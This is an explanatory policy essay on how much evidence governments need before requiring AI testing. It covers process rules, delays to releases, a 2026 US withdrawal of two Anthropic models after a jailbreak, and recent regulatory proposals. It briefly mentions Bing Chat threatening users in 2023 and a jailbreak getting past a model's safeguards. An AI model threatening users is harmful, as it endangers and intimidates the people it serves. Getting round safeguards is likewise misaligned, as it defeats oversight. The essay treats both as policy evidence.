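Governments are deciding whether to make AI testing compulsory, though no one has yet shown that a testing rule reduces harm. If they wait for proof, an avoidable disaster may come first, but if they act without it, they may spend decades keeping a rule that does little good, as may have happened with parts of ethics review.

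### How much evidence should a rule need?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their main condition, that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Bommasani's group also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. If a model gives a would-be poisoner only information available in a library, withholding the model protects nobody and prevents other people from using it.

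The best argument for this position is that a rule aimed at a guessed danger will impose burdens but may not bring benefits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that there are no past data for calibrating predictions about artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental tasks. The hold-back calculation described earlier has the same problem. The rule was worthwhile if one model in 100 was dangerous and a net loss if one in 200 was. Nobody can tell those two rates apart today, so a legislator can get either answer by choosing which rate to assume.

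Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and there is no data on a danger that has never occurred. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a risk of failure of more than one in four per flight.

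They also point out that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. Some people asking for stricter rules also run AI companies, and may gain if smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

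The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

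One paper lists 15 process rules that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real. For example, developers would have to register their models and report their risk assessments and any serious incidents. By the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, while the United States and Britain had each adopted only one, the creation of a government AI institute.

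Casper and colleagues answer the objection that these rules would burden developers by arguing that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. Another objection is that disclosure will lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

Process rules can also delay a model, which is a more serious problem. One of the 15 is an independent risk assessment. Requiring it before release could delay a model by about a month if evaluators took the 20 business days they often need, according to their AEF-1 standard.

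Process rules may also produce paperwork that doesn't show whether people are safer, as ethics review did. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions. A company can describe its policies at length without showing how well they work. Rules that require figures, such as the number of incidents for a given amount of use, would do more to settle the dispute.

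In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and others agreed that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The two sides are therefore fairly close on disclosure and disagree mainly about whether a government should stop a model before anyone has measured the danger.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough safety commitments early, expect mistakes, and test and revise the commitments as they do their products. Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on whether a commitment is rigorous and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it left open. But revisions are a good sign only if they respond to evidence, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks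 without a clear explanation.

### The cost of waiting

Holding back a model until it seems safe can lead to deaths, and so can holding back a rule until it seems justified. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about both dangers in September 2026. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes him on his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But Amodei also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

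Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled a similar choice for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and in many of them it saved more than half a million over the following decades. Most of the gain comes in later years, because the cars improve with experience and people take years to switch to them.

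Crash records since then are encouraging about the cars, but they don't test the policy. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. Human drivers in the United States have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one death would be expected over that distance even if Waymo's cars were no safer. Serious injuries are therefore a surrogate for deaths, though a fairly good one. The cars have also passed the stricter 75 percent standard for serious injuries, and the evidence for this came from driving on public roads.

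Early release can also set a technology back. In 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, another driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the next year.

The RAND result is hard to apply to frontier models. A self-driving car replaces a human driver whose crash rate is well known, and a bad car can cause only a limited number of deaths before someone takes it off the road. Frontier models have no such benchmark, and their worst harms have no obvious limit. But they too may become safer through use, and if they do, a rule that prevents all use also prevents some of the learning that makes them safer.

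Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a drug. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said that the government might require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. The essay's example is the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. That delay hurt people with certain conditions, whereas delaying a model might slow medical diagnosis, drug discovery, fraud detection and much else at the same time.

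The number of uses is a good reason to expect large benefits, but the harm from a delay also depends on what people can use in the meantime. Someone waiting for a new model still has the previous version and its competitors, whereas many heart patients in the 1960s had no comparable substitute. People therefore lose only the new model's advantage over the best one still available, for as long as the delay lasts. Attackers can find substitutes too, as in Commey's model, so a delay does less good.

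*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, uses OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output, with the gains accumulating over a decade. If a testing rule delayed all of that growth by a month, annual output would be about £3 billion lower than it would otherwise have been. That is an upper limit. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because a rule would delay only the newest models and businesses are still learning to use the older ones.

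Delays to development add up over successive models, but delays to release don't, as long as the developer keeps working on the next model. If every model has to wait 30 days before release, the public is always a month behind. Suppose instead that a new generation of models takes six months to build, and each must wait 90 days before anyone can use it to help build its successor. If no other work went on during the wait, there would be four generations in three years instead of six. In practice people and older models would keep working, so the effect would be smaller.

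### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It allowed them back on 1 July. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that the order did not follow a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety tests. According to Sexton, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government did not restrict it. When the government lifted the restrictions, it did not explain why or describe any changes that had made the model safe.

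An evaluator could still estimate whether the withdrawal did more good than harm. They could use Anthropic's records to measure how much people used the models before 12 June, and survey users to find out how many switched to other models and what work they had to postpone. To estimate the harm prevented, they would need to know how many people had used the jailbreak to do damage, how much more damage those people would have done in 19 days, and how much they could have done with GPT-5.5 instead.

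Suppose, with invented figures, that the withdrawal cost Anthropic and its users $10 million a day, or $190 million in total. If there was a 1 percent chance that someone would have used the jailbreak for a major attack during that time, the withdrawal was worthwhile only if the attack would have caused more than $19 billion in harm. If attackers could have done half of that damage with another company's model, the threshold rises to $38 billion. With a 10 percent chance of an attack, both thresholds fall by a factor of ten.

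The withdrawal is unusually useful for research because it began with little warning, applied worldwide and ended on a known date, while another company's similar model stayed on sale. Researchers could get a reasonable estimate of what users lost by comparing use of the two companies' models before, during and after the withdrawal. Unlike patients who miss out on an unapproved drug, Anthropic's customers knew exactly what they had lost. However, the withdrawal lasted 19 days, which is far too short to detect a change in the number of rare attacks.

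Some of the harm may last longer than the withdrawal. In July, the British Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the recent American restrictions as a warning about relying on allies for essential technology (*Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*). If other countries respond by buying less capable models or building their own, an evaluator who counted only the days lost to the withdrawal would miss most of the harm.

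A developer can hold back its own model too. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to an executive, it "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough. The executive gave more of an explanation than the government did in June, but offered it as evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes safety. Without the test results and the pass mark, outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

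Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Under such a rule, the government would have had to renew the June order by a set date or let it lapse, and a requirement to give reasons would have shown whether the government had learned anything new.

### Ways to make a rule answer to its results

An expiry date ends a rule unless the legislature renews it. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which gave the FDA its review deadlines, has to be renewed by Congress every five years. These renewals gave Congress a chance to consider evidence about the deadlines. But legislators can renew a popular rule without looking at what it achieved, or let a useful one lapse because they are busy. Five years would also be too long for most AI rules, since the models would have changed several times.

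A review date leaves the rule in force but requires someone to examine it. This avoids accidental lapses, though it also makes it easier for officials to conclude that everything is fine. Calendar reviews can also come too late. A more capable model can make an old approval unsafe, as happened with internet access in AISI's hacking tests, so the arrival of such a model would be a better trigger for a review than the end of a year.

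Officials can also say in advance which result would make them tighten, loosen or drop the rule, much as researchers register a trial's endpoint before it starts. That result has to be measurable, and people will try to influence whatever is measured. The condition may also miss a harm that nobody thought of, so a rule probably needs a review date as well.

A pilot phase tests the rule on a few companies or for a limited time. It will reveal practical problems, such as evaluators who can't get access. But if the companies volunteer, the pilot provides little evidence about reluctant ones. Evaluators also still need a staggered start to have a comparison group.

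The case for acting without this evidence is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. A company can release a delayed model a month later, but it can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Commons committee therefore wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The same reasoning applies to rules, which can be very hard to remove once agencies and auditors depend on them.

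### Four recent proposals

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American standards body on 14 July 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Under the plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would at first voluntarily share their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Models would have to pass the body's tests before release in the US market once the method had been "shown to be effective and robust". The body would update the tests regularly, perhaps every three months at first, and would eventually write its own secret ones. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

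This pilot has the right sort of condition, because a test that can't find dangerous models shouldn't decide which models people may use. But Hassabis doesn't say what would count as effective, who would decide, or how long the voluntary phase could last. One possible standard is how often the tests catch models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. If they caught all 30 such models, the rule of three would put the share they miss at no more than about 10 percent. The standard would also need a limit on false alarms, because a test that flags every model would catch all 30 too.

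If the tests became mandatory, the plan would then mostly provide for tightening the rules. Hassabis says the body could demand more, and even coordinate a slowdown, if the situation became serious enough. He gives no condition for making the tests voluntary again.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he had previously asked for little more than transparency rules and now thought the evidence of risk justified more. His proposals of 30 November go further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include compulsory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

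The wait would give people time to study a model before it helps build a stronger one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of such work for 14 days, except for safety research. Each wait would end unless the agency extended it, but Amodei doesn't say what would show that the required wait was too long or the rule unnecessary.

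Companies could find out by recording the day they or outside evaluators discovered each serious problem in a new model. If nearly all the problems appeared within Anthropic's 14 days, a 90-day wait would be hard to justify. If many appeared after day 60, even 90 days might be too short. They should also record how long each problem took to fix, since the wait is partly for fixing problems.

Critics attack the plan from both directions. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, which would have no built-in way to respond if researchers learned to control it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says much about aligning AI but doesn't address aligning the officials who could stop it, and he expects the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Neither criticism depends on the length of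 the wait, so the log of discoveries would not settle them.

In a report published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's protections, including no legal right to examine models and no power to stop an unsafe one. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the proposed remedy, a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, delay a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI. Developers would have to reassess a system whenever its abilities, safeguards or uses changed materially.

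The committee says that regulation must become more flexible. Reassessing an AI system after a material change is a good way to keep the tests up to date, but nothing similar would make ministers reassess the rules. Defining acceptable risk would help, because an evaluator could then check whether the rules were keeping risk below the limit.

In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that ministers would consider legislation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He did not say how they would measure this. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that in December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that Britain could lose access to frontier models if testing became compulsory. Researchers could test that prediction using the EU, which has had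 binding duties since August 2025, by counting the models that companies released later in the EU than in Britain, or never released there.

In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI research would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would be worth having either way. They say each measure should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should not slow the spread of existing AI, put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. It should also have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the automation of AI research and its risks prove unlikely.

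Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, but leave disclosure about the underlying science voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, already includes some of these legal duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The less a rule costs, the smaller the chance of a real risk needed to justify it. If a reporting duty costs the industry $20 million a year and would avoid $1 billion in harm if the risk is real, it is worth having when the chance that the risk is real exceeds 2 percent. Holding back 10 models a year at $50 million each would cost $500 million, so the chance would need to exceed 50 percent for the same avoided harm. This comparison favors the reporting duty too much, because a report prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

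Fist and colleagues also state a condition for tightening rules. They would set thresholds in advance for when automated research becomes dangerous. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Their criteria also imply when to drop a measure, since a disclosure rule that turned out to be expensive, or that mainly hurt careful companies, would fail those criteria.

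| Proposal | What would tighten the rule | What result would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Proof that the tests work, or a more serious situation | Failure to prove that the tests work would keep them voluntary, but there is no measure of success |
| Amodei | An agency's decision to extend a wait | None stated |
| Commons committee | A material change in an AI system triggers reassessment | None stated |
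| Institute for Progress | Crossing a danger threshold for automated research | High costs if the risk proves small, or harm to cautious companies, but without figures |

The Institute for Progress comes closest to stating in advance what would count against its proposals, and Hassabis does this only for the voluntary phase. Neither gives a numerical threshold, so officials who wanted to keep a rule could nearly always argue that it had met the standard.

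Who judges the result matters as much as the number. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the standards body's money, and that body would presumably help decide whether its own tests had worked. Before anyone made the tests compulsory, a pilot could borrow two features of the reformed factory audits in Gujarat, the central pool of money and the rechecks by outsiders.
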